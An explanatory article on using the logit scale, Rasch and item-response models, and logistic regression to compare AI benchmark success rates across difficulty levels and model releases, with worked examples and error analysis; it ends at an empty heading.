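# Comparing AI success and failure rates on the logit scale across difficulty levels and model releases

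## What is a logit, and why use it instead of a percentage?

The logit of a success rate is the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Statisticians have used it since the 1940s for outcomes with only two possibilities, such as death or survival, and AI evaluators now apply it to passes and fails. Percentages are poorly suited to comparing progress on easy and hard tasks from one model release to the next. A rise from 50 to 60 percent on hard tasks and a rise from 89 to 99 percent on easy tasks are both ten percentage points, but the first removes one failure in five and the second removes ten in eleven. On the logit scale, the two rises are 0.41 and 2.50. If a better model multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, the models' results form parallel lines on this scale, and evaluators can compare progress at different difficulty levels by subtraction.

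### From success rate to logit

If a model succeeds in k of n attempts, its success rate, p, is k/n and its failure rate is 1 − p. The odds are p/(1 − p), or successes per failure. A model that succeeds 90 times in 100 has odds of 9, and one that succeeds 25 times in 100 has odds of one third.

Odds are lopsided. Every model that fails more often than it succeeds has odds somewhere between 0 and 1, while the models that mostly succeed have the whole range from 1 to infinity. The logarithm evens this out:

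logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even chance now sits at zero, with negative values below it and positive values above. The inverse function, which statisticians call the inverse logit or the logistic function, turns a logit x back into a success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A logit of 1 corresponds to 73 percent, a logit of 2 to 88 percent and a logit of 3 to 95 percent.

| Success rate | Failure rate | Odds | Logit |
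|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.60 |

Rates of exactly 0 and 100 percent are missing from the table because they have no finite logit.

In the middle rows, the success rate goes from 10 percent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90. The odds triple at each step, so the logit rises by 1.10, which is ln 3, even though the steps measure 15, 25, 25 and 15 percentage points. In general, adding a constant c to the logit multiplies the odds by e^c wherever the model started, because ln(odds) + c = ln(odds × e^c). Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and adding 2.30 multiplies them by ten. The difference between two models' logits is therefore the logarithm of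 their odds ratio, which is one model's odds divided by the other's.

### Why percentage points mislead near the ends

A change of one percentage point corresponds to more logits the further the percentage is from 50. Going from 49.5 to 50.5 percent adds 0.04 logits, from 89.5 to 90.5 adds 0.11, and from 98.5 to 99.5 adds 1.1. A small change in the probability p changes the logit by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is lowest at 50 percent and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

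Stahel (2021), in *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values*, argues for the logit on grounds of practical importance. A five-point gain from 50 percent is, in his judgment, barely relevant, but from 5 percent it is large, and from above 95 percent it is impossible. On the logit scale, the steps from 50 to 55 percent and from 10 to 12 percent both measure 0.2. Stahel finds equal logit differences "intuitively quite comparable in relevance" and recommends measuring effects on proportions this way. A reader who does not share this intuition needs another reason to treat equal logit differences as equal progress.

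Logits are also better suited to fitting straight lines. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a study that links doctors' examination results to later disciplinary sanctions, notes that a straight line fitted to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1, whereas the logit runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. For example, a benchmark score of 90 percent that kept rising six points a year would pass 100 percent within two years. A straight line fitted to logits always converts back to a score between 0 and 100 percent.

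Both reasons matter more as scores climb. Leading models now routinely score above 90 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes the benchmark as no longer able to distinguish them. The logit spreads such scores out again: 92 and 96 percent are 0.74 logits apart, almost as far as 50 and 68 percent. But it adds no information, and if faulty answer keys cause some of the remaining failures, the logit magnifies their effect too.

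Percentage points are still the right unit for some purposes. If an office gives a model 1,000 tasks a month and repairs each failure by hand, raising the success rate from 50 to 60 percent saves 100 repairs a month, and so does raising it from 89 to 99 percent. The logit is better suited to measuring how much the model itself has changed.

### Failure rates and rare events

Some evaluations report successes and others report failures, such as wrong answers or unwarranted refusals. On the logit scale the choice makes no difference beyond the sign. The odds of failure are (1 − p)/p, the reciprocal of the odds of success, and the logarithm of a reciprocal is the original logarithm with its sign reversed:

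logit(1 − p) = −logit(p)

The relative change in a percentage depends on whether you measure successes or failures. A model that goes from 95 to 97.5 percent success has improved its success rate by less than 3 percent in relative terms, but it has halved its failure rate. Both figures are correct, so a company can publicize whichever sounds better. On the logit scale, the success rate rises by 0.72 and the failure rate falls by the same amount.

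Laboratory medicine has a version of this problem. Seiffert, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Use of logit transformation within statistical analyses of experimental results*, simulated 26 laboratories measuring two kinds of immune cell that make up about 95 and 5 percent of a sample. Each laboratory's two figures add up to 100, so they carry the same information. Under a common rule, which passes a laboratory if its figure is within 30 percent of the average, all 26 passed on the larger share but six failed on the smaller. With limits set on the logit scale, one laboratory failed on each. The simulation shows that a rule based on relative percentages can both pass and fail a laboratory on the same set of measurements. It cannot show that real laboratories err in this way, because it drew its random errors on the logit scale.

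When an event is rare, a logit difference has an even simpler reading. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, an exchange about the risk of disease, write the odds ratio for two rates p1 and p0 as

odds ratio = (p1 / p0) / ( (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) )

If both rates are low, 1 − p1 and 1 − p0 are both close to one, so the second bracket is also close to one and the odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of rates. The logit difference is then almost the logarithm of that ratio. In the example of risks of 2.5 and 1 percent, the ratio of rates is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54 (own calculation). *Key Measures in Epidemiology* puts the limit of the approximation at rates of about 10 percent. Above that limit, according to *Distributional interaction*, the odds ratio increasingly overstates the ratio of rates.

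The odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of rates. *What's the Risk*, a guide for medical readers, compares risks of 0.2 and 0.1 percent with risks of 90 and 45 percent. The ratio of rates is 2 in both pairs, but the odds ratios are 2.0 and 11, and the logit differences are 0.69 and 2.40 (own calculation). A logit difference of 0.69 therefore means "about twice as often" only when the event is rare.

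The approximation is useful for AI systems at both ends of the scale, because switching between success and failure rates only reverses the logit's sign. If a model leaks confidential text in 0.4 percent of runs and its successor does so in 0.1 percent, their logits differ by 1.39, which is also ln 4 to two decimal places. The same models keep the text private in 99.6 and 99.9 percent of runs, and those rates are also 1.39 logits apart. Near the top of a benchmark, a gain in logits is therefore roughly the natural logarithm of the factor by which failures have shrunk. The rise from 89 to 99 percent cuts failures elevenfold, and ln 11 is 2.40, close to the exact gain of 2.50 logits.

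### Items, difficulty levels, cells and releases

An item is one test question, task or prompt. A difficulty level is a group of items that evaluators treat as about equally hard. A release is one model version in a series from one or more developers. A cell is one model's results on one difficulty level, with k successes in n attempts. The table below uses invented figures for two releases and three difficulty levels. Each level has 40 items, and each release attempts every item five times, which gives six cells of 200 attempts each.

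| Difficulty level | Release 1 | Logit | Release 2 | Logit | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 180 of 200 (90%) | 2.20 | 193 of 200 (96.5%) | 3.32 | 6.5 | 1.12 |
| Medium | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.00 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1.10 | 25 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 20 of 200 (10%) | −2.20 | 50 of 200 (25%) | −1.10 | 15 | 1.10 |

At each difficulty level, the second release's odds of success are roughly three times those of its predecessor, so in logits it improved by about the same amount everywhere. In percentages, the same improvement appears mainly on medium items and hardly at all on easy ones.

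Reading down a column of logits gives a model's difficulty slope, the rate at which its logit changes along a scale of difficulty. Here both releases lose about 2.2 logits per level. Reading across a row gives the release trend, the rate at which the logit at one difficulty level changes from release to release, which here is about 1.1 logits per release. The equal-slope assumption is that models differ by the same number of logits at every difficulty level. The invented figures satisfy it by design, but real ones may not. The figures also don't show that a single attempt can change the logit more in one cell than in another. One more failure by the second release would lower its logit by 0.14 in the easy cell and by 0.03 in the medium one.

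Evaluators already arrange results this way. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models offer useful help beyond what the user asked for, counts passes and attempts in cells. Each cell pairs a model with either one of 24 communication styles or one of three kinds of situation that call for help, depending on the analysis. It then plots the logit of each model's pass rate against a shared scale of difficulty.

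Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so the logit of the raw success rate levels off near −1.10 however hard the items become. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) accounts for this with a curve that starts from the guessing rate c instead of zero. Rearranging its formula gives an adjusted success rate of (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the raw rate. A raw 40 percent on four-option items becomes 20 percent, and the logit drops from −0.41 to −1.39 (own calculation). The correction matters most at hard levels, where guessing would otherwise flatten a weak model's line.

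### The other meaning of "logit" in AI

Machine-learning researchers also use "logit" in a different sense, for the raw score a language model computes at each step for every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Under softmax, the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the vocabulary held only those two tokens, that difference would be the logit of the first one's probability. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgment in language models, relies on this relationship. It adds up the probabilities of four words of approval, such as "acceptable" and "yes", and those of four words of disapproval, then takes the logarithm of the first sum divided by the second.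 It uses logarithms because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59 percent of the examples, and shifts in plain probability look negligible in that range.

A network's score difference describes how a model weighs possible next words on one prompt, whereas the logit of a success rate summarises how often a model succeeded over many attempts, which requires only counts of passes and fails. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports score differences only for open-source models, but its right-or-wrong counts cover closed models too. From here on, "logit" means the logarithm of the odds of success, or of failure where the text says so.

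### Origin in dose-response experiments

The logit comes from bioassay, the measurement of a drug's or poison's strength by its effect on living things. The entomologist Chester Bliss faced the problem of percentages near 0 and 100 while studying insecticides. *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (Bliss, 1935) describes how the share of insects killed follows an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, changing least near 0 and 100 percent and most near 50. Bliss therefore converted each percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, and added 5 to avoid negative numbers. He had named this unit the probit, for "probability unit", in two short notes in 1934. If 38 of 40 beetles die, the mortality is 95 percent, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the probit is 6.645. In most of the cases tested, the probits fell on a straight line when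 plotted against the logarithm of the dose.

Ten years later Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed using the logistic curve instead of the normal one. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had devised the logistic curve a century earlier to describe population growth. Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, fitted it to death rates at different drug concentrations and reported that it did somewhat better than the normal curve on seven published examples. He coined "logit" by analogy with "probit". A passage quoted by Barnard (2001), in *"Logit", "Lod" and Log-Odds*, shows that Berkson defined the logit of a rate q as ln(p/q), where p is 1 − q, which has the opposite sign to today's logit.

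Colleagues at first derided the word "logit", according to *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003), but in Cramer's count of articles in statistical journals it overtook "probit" in the early 1970s. The experiments behind both words are structured much like an AI evaluation. On the simplest account, a model solves an item when its ability exceeds the item's difficulty, just as a beetle dies when the dose of poison exceeds its tolerance.

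## Why would models trace parallel lines across difficulty levels?

Suppose that an AI model has a fixed ability, that each difficulty level has a fixed difficulty, and that some luck enters every attempt. An attempt succeeds if ability plus luck exceeds difficulty. If the luck follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every model and level, the success rate p obeys the additive model:

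logit(p) = ability − difficulty

A model's ability and a level's difficulty are both measured in logits, and when the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Chance may enter through randomness in the model's answers or through differences among items at the same level, although averaging over unlike items can distort the curve relating ability to success rate.

### What cancels in a comparison

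Take releases A and B on one level of difficulty d. The difference between their logits is

(ability of B − d) − (ability of A − d) = ability of B − ability of A

Difficulty has cancelled, so the gap between the two releases is the same at every level. Now take one release on an easy level and a hard one:

(ability − easy difficulty) − (ability − hard difficulty) = hard difficulty − easy difficulty

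This time ability has cancelled, and the distance between the two levels is the same for every release.

The additive model therefore implies that every release loses one logit per logit of difficulty, and that the release trend is the same at every difficulty level. Either result implies the other, because both compare the same two releases at the same two levels. The difficulty slope and the release trend are still separate quantities, so if developers speed up or slow down, the trend can change from one release to the next while the slope stays the same. If evaluators measure difficulty in another unit, such as the minutes a person needs for a task, the lines may have a different slope or even bend, but they must all change in the same way.

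The table shows three invented releases, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1.5, at three difficulty levels of −1.5, 0 and 2. Each cell contains the logit, with the success rate in brackets.

| Difficulty level | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Gain from 2 to 3, in points | Gain from 2 to 3, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (−1.5) | 0.5 (62.2%) | 1.5 (81.8%) | 3.0 (95.3%) | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium (0) | −1.0 (26.9%) | 0.0 (50.0%) | 1.5 (81.8%) | 31.8 | 1.5 |
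| Hard (2) | −3.0 (4.7%) | −2.0 (11.9%) | −0.5 (37.8%) | 25.8 | 1.5 |

From the first release to the second, success rates rose by 19.5, 23.1 and 7.2 percentage points, in order from the easiest tasks to the hardest. With the next release, the gain in logits grew from 1.0 to 1.5 at every difficulty level. In percentage points, the same change looks like slower progress on easy tasks, where the gain fell from 19.5 to 13.5, and faster progress on hard tasks, where it more than tripled.

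Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any success rate, so an analyst has to set the zero point by convention. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) fit the additive model to about 80 language models and set the average difficulty to zero.

### Rasch's argument

The additive model for right and wrong answers is named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. The work that led him to it began in 1951, when the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 young adults who had struggled to read at school. Their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, much as evaluators replace a benchmark once models have mastered it, so the scores from different years came from different tests. As Rasch recalls in *On Specific Objectivity*, he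 had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each, which linked the texts to one another. The numbers of misreadings on two texts were roughly proportional across children, so he modelled the expected number of errors as a factor for the child multiplied by a factor for the text.

For test items with right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed a similar product. If θ stands for the person and σ for the easiness of the item, the probability of a correct answer is

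p = θσ / (1 + θσ)

The odds are then θσ. Their logarithm is ln θ + ln σ, which is the additive model again, with ln θ as the ability and −ln σ as the difficulty.

What Rasch valued in this formula was that it lets an analyst remove the person from a comparison of items. Suppose someone answers exactly one of two items correctly. The probability that it was the first is

σ1 / (σ1 + σ2)

and θ does not appear. In the three-release example, if a release solves exactly one of a medium and a hard item, it is the medium one in 88 percent of cases, whichever release it is. Rasch writes that he grasped the importance of this property only after he explained the reading model to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1959, and Frisch kept exclaiming that the person parameter "was eliminated".

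He then set out a general requirement for measurement. A comparison of two people should not depend on which items the tester used or who else took the test, and a comparison of two items should not depend on which people answered them. He called such comparisons "specifically objective", with "specific" meaning that the claim covers only a stated class of people and items. Without this property, he wrote, comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle might depend on the heights of some books on a shelf.

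His example of a comparison that doesn't meet the requirement is a test of two ashtrays, each dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and break at the two highest, so only the middle heights show that one is sturdier. Percentages have the same weakness, because the gap between the second and third releases would vanish on a level that was far too easy or far too hard.

Suppose a single number describes each person, each item and each outcome, and the outcome depends smoothly on the person and the item. Rasch also proved that comparisons can then be independent of the items only if some transformation turns this relationship into a sum. If we treat the success probability as the outcome, the theorem supports using an additive scale but doesn't determine which one. The logit comes from a stronger requirement, that the analyst can eliminate the person's number using only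 their total number of correct answers.

Rasch stated what a good comparison requires, but whether AI models behave additively, and so meet that requirement, is an empirical question. His followers often blame the test when results don't meet it. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies his approach to ratings of hateful comments, treats poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, not as a reason to adjust the statistical model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) likewise aims to build a test that meets Rasch's requirements. This approach is sensible for building an exam but risky for studying whether AI progress is uneven, because discarding the items on which models diverge would discard the evidence of unevenness.

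### Unequal slopes: lines that fan out or cross

The two-parameter model relaxes the assumption with a multiplier, a:

logit(p) = a(ability − difficulty)

The parameter a is larger when luck matters less. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces the idea to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who in 1952 used the normal curve instead of the logistic one. In the standard version, each item has its own a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that a low value implies that even some able models fail the item. A wrong answer key would have that effect.

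When two releases are compared on the same level, difficulty still cancels but the multiplier a does not, so their logits differ by a times the difference in ability. If a is 0.5 on the easy level of the example, 1 on the medium level and 1.5 on the hard level, the second and third releases still differ by 1.5 in ability, but their logits differ by 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. The gap between their lines therefore widens as difficulty increases. An evaluator who assumed that a was the same on every level would conclude that the third release had improved most on hard tasks, when the hard items were only more sensitive to the same improvement.

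Lines that fan out this way never cross. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that as long as every a is positive, the model with the higher ability has the higher predicted success rate on every item.

The lines can cross if the slope a is a property of the AI model instead. Suppose model A has ability 0 and a slope of 0.5, while model B has ability 0.5 and a slope of 1.5. On the example's three difficulty levels, A succeeds 68, 50 and 27 percent of the time, and B succeeds 95, 68 and 10 percent. Their lines cross at a difficulty of 0.75. Model B is far more reliable on easy tasks, but its success rate falls faster as difficulty rises, so which model is better, and by how much, depends on the level.

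Published values of *a* may use different units. A teaching module from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) multiplies *a* by 1.7 in its formula, so a slope of 1 there is a slope of 1.7 here. *Some Latent Trait Models* explains that this factor keeps the logistic curve within 0.01 of the cumulative normal curve.

Extra parameters usually improve the fit, but what they capture may not carry over to another test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to the answers of about 100 language models on translated benchmarks. Each added parameter, the third of which allows for guessing, improved the fit in most cases. But on a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the two-parameter model's difficulty estimates had an agreement score of 0.53 across languages,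 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its slopes, which measure how sharply each item separates models, scored only 0.19. The slopes agreed well when each language was refitted on separate halves of the models, so estimation noise probably doesn't fully explain the low score. Translation seems to change an item's slope much more than its difficulty.

### What equal slopes would buy

If the lines are parallel, one number describes the gap between two models. A release that is 1.5 logits ahead of another on easy tasks is also 1.5 logits ahead on medium and hard ones. This holds even if the two releases took different tests, provided the tests' difficulties are on a common scale. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) uses the additive model this way, treating entire benchmarks as difficulty levels. It puts the exam MMLU at −1.08, the graduate-level science test GPQA at 0.05 and the trick questions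 of SimpleBench at 1.71. A model with an ability of 1 would then score about 89, 72 and 33 percent on the three (own calculation).

Parallel lines would also allow forecasts. Suppose a fourth release in the example has attempted only the easy level and succeeded 98 percent of the time. Its logit there is 3.89, and the hard level is 3.5 logits harder, so its expected logit on hard tasks is 0.39, or 60 percent. But small changes in the easy score would shift this forecast considerably. An easy score of 97 percent would give 49 percent on the hard level, and 99 percent would give 75 percent. Unequal slopes would cause errors of similar size. If this release lost 1.2 logits per unit of difficulty instead of 1, its expected hard score would be 42 percent.

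Such a forecast also needs difficulty values that apply to models outside the original sample. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted Rasch's model to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and sorted the items into ten levels. They then tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used in the fitting, and accuracy fell consistently as the levels got harder. This supports the order of the levels but not the distances between them, which a forecast needs. Human judgments of difficulty are a poor substitute. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another.

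It may be impossible to estimate how difficult the hardest items are. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), all 32 models failed on the same 43 of 500 programming items in every run. These results put a lower limit on the difficulty of those items but no upper limit, so scores on easier items can't indicate how soon a better model will solve them.

### Testing for an interaction

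To test the equal-slope assumption, an analyst adds a term that can take a separate value for each combination of model and level:

logit(p) = ability − difficulty + interaction

If all the interaction terms are zero, the lines are parallel. Two releases and two levels leave room for just one such term, which is a difference between differences:

interaction = (gain in logits on the hard level) − (gain in logits on the easy level)

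For the second and third releases in the example, the interaction is 1.5 − 1.5 logits, or zero. The same subtraction in percentage points gives 12.3. If the third release had scored 30 percent on the hard level instead of 37.8, its gain there would have been 1.15 logits and the interaction would have been −0.35.

With more releases and levels, there are (releases − 1) × (levels − 1) free interaction terms, or four in the example. With a single release there are none, because the difficulties alone can fit any set of scores exactly. The analyst fits the results with and without the interaction terms, each time choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods (the logarithms of those probabilities). If the lines are parallel and the attempts are independent, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution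 with as many degrees of freedom as there are free interaction terms. A value far out in the upper tail is evidence that the lines are not parallel.

This general test checks for any departure from parallel lines. An evaluator who suspects that newer releases gain most on hard tasks can instead give each release its own difficulty slope, using difficulty values from other models. This adds one parameter per release after the first, and it takes fewer attempts to detect a gain that changes steadily with difficulty.

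Rasch ran an early version of the test on his reading data. He grouped the children by their total number of misreadings and checked whether each text accounted for the same share of errors in every group. If the shares had differed between groups, the texts' relative difficulty would have depended on the reader. He reported that the data passed "beautifully".

Language models can fail such a test badly when the groups are different kinds of task. Luo and colleagues describe a small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, differ by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. They report scores of 92.0 percent for Phi and 56.0 percent for DeepSeek on a task about the order of adjectives, and 21.6 percent for Phi and 55.6 percent for DeepSeek on one about geometric shapes. Phi leads by 2.2 logits on the first task and trails by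 1.5 on the second, an interaction of 3.7 logits (own calculation).

An interaction need not reflect a difference in skill. In the same data, the model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right on one logic task and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Grouping those items by answer would have produced a very large interaction, most likely because the model nearly always favoured "Yes".

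Sometimes researchers want to measure the interaction itself. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's logits in English and in a local language, first on general questions and then on questions about local culture. English led by an average of 0.79 logits on the general questions. When they subtracted this gap from the one on cultural questions, the remainder favoured the local language in 98 percent of cases, which they attribute to better access to local knowledge. The subtraction assumes that translation doesn't change an item's difficulty. But the general questions were translated from English and the cultural ones from the local language, so if translation makes items even slightly harder, it also shifts the remainder toward the local language.

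A test that finds no interaction is weak evidence that the lines are parallel when each cell has few attempts. With 20 per cell, lines that diverge substantially may still look parallel.

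## How much of a logit difference could be chance?

Chance alone can make parallel lines appear to diverge or diverging lines appear parallel. A release with a true success rate of 50 percent will usually succeed in 40 to 60 of 100 attempts, so its observed logit will usually fall between −0.41 and 0.41. Near 0 and 100 percent, where results on many safety tests and nearly solved benchmarks lie, the noise in logits is several times larger.

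### The standard error of a cell's logit

If n attempts are independent and share one success probability p, the observed rate k/n has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Multiplying this by 1/(p(1 − p)), the factor that converts small changes in p into logits, gives the approximate standard error of the logit:

standard error = 1 / √( np(1 − p) )

Evaluators don't know p, so they put k/n in its place, and the formula becomes √(1/k + 1/(n − k)). The smaller of the two counts contributes more to the standard error. A cell with five failures has a standard error of at least about 0.45 logits, however many successes it has.

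The table shows how the error of a cell with 100 attempts depends on the success rate.

| True success rate | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 25% or 75% | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a fixed number of attempts, as the success rate approaches 0 or 100 percent, the error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. At a success rate of 1 percent, an error of one percentage point is as large as the rate itself. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the error, so a cell at 1 percent needs about 2,500 attempts to be as precise in logits as a cell at 50 percent with 100 attempts.

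The formula treats the logit curve as straight over the range of the noise. This works well with dozens of successes and failures but poorly with one or two.

### Noise in gains and interactions

The gain from one release to the next contains the noise of two cells. If the cells are independent, their squared errors add up:

standard error of gain = √( (error of cell 1)² + (error of cell 2)² )

With 200 attempts per level for each release, the newer of the two invented releases gained 1.12 logits over the older on easy items and 1.10 on medium and hard ones. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either way, are 0.24 to 2.00 for the easy gain, 0.68 to 1.52 for the medium one and 0.54 to 1.66 for the hard one. The easy interval is the widest because the newer release failed only seven times on easy items.

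An interaction combines the noise from four cells. In this example, the interaction between the easy and hard levels is −0.02 logits with a standard error of 0.53, so its interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.0. The results fit parallel lines almost perfectly, but the gain on hard items could still be a full logit larger or smaller than the gain on easy ones. With 20 attempts per cell and all four success rates near 50 percent, the standard error is 0.89, and only an interaction beyond 1.75 logits in either direction could be distinguished from chance. These figures are based on independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same item usually have similar results, which can make the real errors larger.

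### Zero cells and the half-count correction

A cell with no successes has odds of zero, so its logit is minus infinity, and a cell with no failures has a logit of plus infinity. Such cells are common in small evaluations. For example, a release with a true success rate of 2 percent has no successes in 67 percent of cells of 20 attempts. Dropping those cells would bias the comparison, because the remaining cells would overstate the release's success rate.

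The usual remedy is to add half a success and half a failure:

corrected logit = ln( (k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5) )

Statisticians call this the empirical logit. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, credit the correction to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956). Gart and Zweifel (1967), in *On the bias of various estimators of the logit and its variance*, compared it with other corrections in small samples.

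The choice of one half has a mathematical reason. If an analyst adds a constant a to both counts, the average error of the resulting logit is roughly

(a − ½)(1 − 2p) / ( np(1 − p) )

This term is zero when a = ½. Smaller constants leave the logit too far from zero on average, and larger ones leave it too close. But the formula is only the first term of a series, and the remaining terms matter when np or n(1 − p) is small. For the release with a 2 percent success rate and 20 attempts, the true logit is −3.89 and the corrected logit averages −3.30. The statistician David Cox had suggested subtracting a half for weighted regression, but Gart and colleagues concluded that neither correction reduces bias in all cases.

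Near a perfect score, the correction strongly affects the result. On a test of 43 items, scores of 41, 42 and 43 have corrected logits of 2.81, 3.34 and 4.47, so the last item adds 1.12 logits and the one before it adds 0.53. A release with a true success rate of 97 percent would get 41 right in 23 percent of runs, 42 in 36 percent and all 43 in 27 percent. It could therefore appear to gain or lose more than 1.5 logits even if its true success rate stayed the same. The value for a perfect score also depends on the constant, and adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises it from 4.47 to 6.07.

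With few attempts, the correction also limits how low or high a logit can go. If a cell has eight attempts, the lowest possible value is ln(0.5/8.5), or −2.83, however hard the items are. The next table shows how this limit affects two invented releases whose true logits differ by 2 at every level.

| Difficulty level | Older release: true logit | Older release: average corrected logit | Newer release: true logit | Newer release: average corrected logit | True gain | Apparent gain |
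|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium | −3.0 | −2.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Hard | −5.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The weaker release's true logit falls by 4 between the easy and hard levels, but its corrected logit falls by only 1.8. As a result, the improvement between releases seems to shrink as tasks get harder. This error is a bias in the average rather than chance, so adding releases or difficulty levels wouldn't remove it. That would take more attempts per cell or a different method.

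### Fitting the counts instead of the logits

Logistic regression avoids the problem by never calculating a logit for each cell. It assumes the same straight line, but chooses the line that makes the observed counts most probable, which means that it maximizes the sum over all cells of

k ln(p) + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

where p is the success rate that the line predicts for that cell. A cell with no successes contributes n ln(1 − p), which is finite. For eight failures in eight attempts, this term is −0.08 if the line predicts 1 percent and −0.008 if it predicts 0.1 percent. The cell favours low predictions but hardly distinguishes between these two, which is appropriate because eight failures reveal little about the difference.

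Suppose a release makes eight attempts at each of four equally spaced difficulty levels and succeeds 3, 1, 0 and 0 times. A straight line fitted to the corrected logits has a slope of −0.84 per level. Weighting each point by its estimated precision changes the slope to −0.91. Logistic regression on the same counts gives −1.89, with a standard error of about 1.0. The standard error is large because 32 attempts are too few to estimate a slope precisely, but the two lines fitted to the corrected logits are also too flat on average when many of the counts are zero.

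*Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression* (Donnelly and Verkuilen, 2017) compared the two methods in simulations, because many psycholinguists were using the empirical logit in place of logistic regression. The empirical logit generally gave biased estimates when success rates were close to 0 or 1, and the bias was worse when each rate came from very few observations. In some circumstances the bias produced spurious interactions and raised the false positive rate to an unacceptable level. This is a serious problem for tests of the equal-slope assumption.

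The harm depends on the data. *Flattened logistic regression* (2016), a blog post about Donnelly and Verkuilen's paper, reanalysed a word-learning experiment with six trials per data point. It compared the empirical logit, ordinary logistic regression and the paper's proposed alternative, which adds a small constant such as 0.1 to both counts before the regression. All three showed very similar patterns, though the post's author still preferred ordinary logistic regression as the default.

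Berkson (1955), in *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X2 Estimates of the Logistic Function*, reported that the minimum chi-square method had a lower variance in small samples than maximum likelihood. Its bias was usually somewhat larger, but he judged the biases of both methods small enough to ignore. That tradeoff may suit a single bioassay, but it is less suitable for comparing many releases, because averaging over releases reduces variance without reducing a shared bias.

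Logistic regression can still produce infinite estimates. If a release fails every attempt at every level, no finite ability fits its results best. If it succeeds at every easy attempt and fails at every hard one, no finite difficulty slope fits best. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage* (2018) studies one solution, which is to add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite and shrinks them towards zero. For a single cell, this penalty gives exactly the half-count correction. In a regression, it acts on the whole line instead of adding half to every cell, so cells with plenty of successes and failures can help set the estimate for a cell with no successes or no failures.

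The slides of *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* recommend logistic regression for pass/fail results in AI evaluations. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied an extended form of logistic regression to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The extended form also estimates how difficulty varies among questions. According to NIST's summary, it gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower confidence intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions about the questions, so they can be trusted only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

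### Error bars on small evaluations

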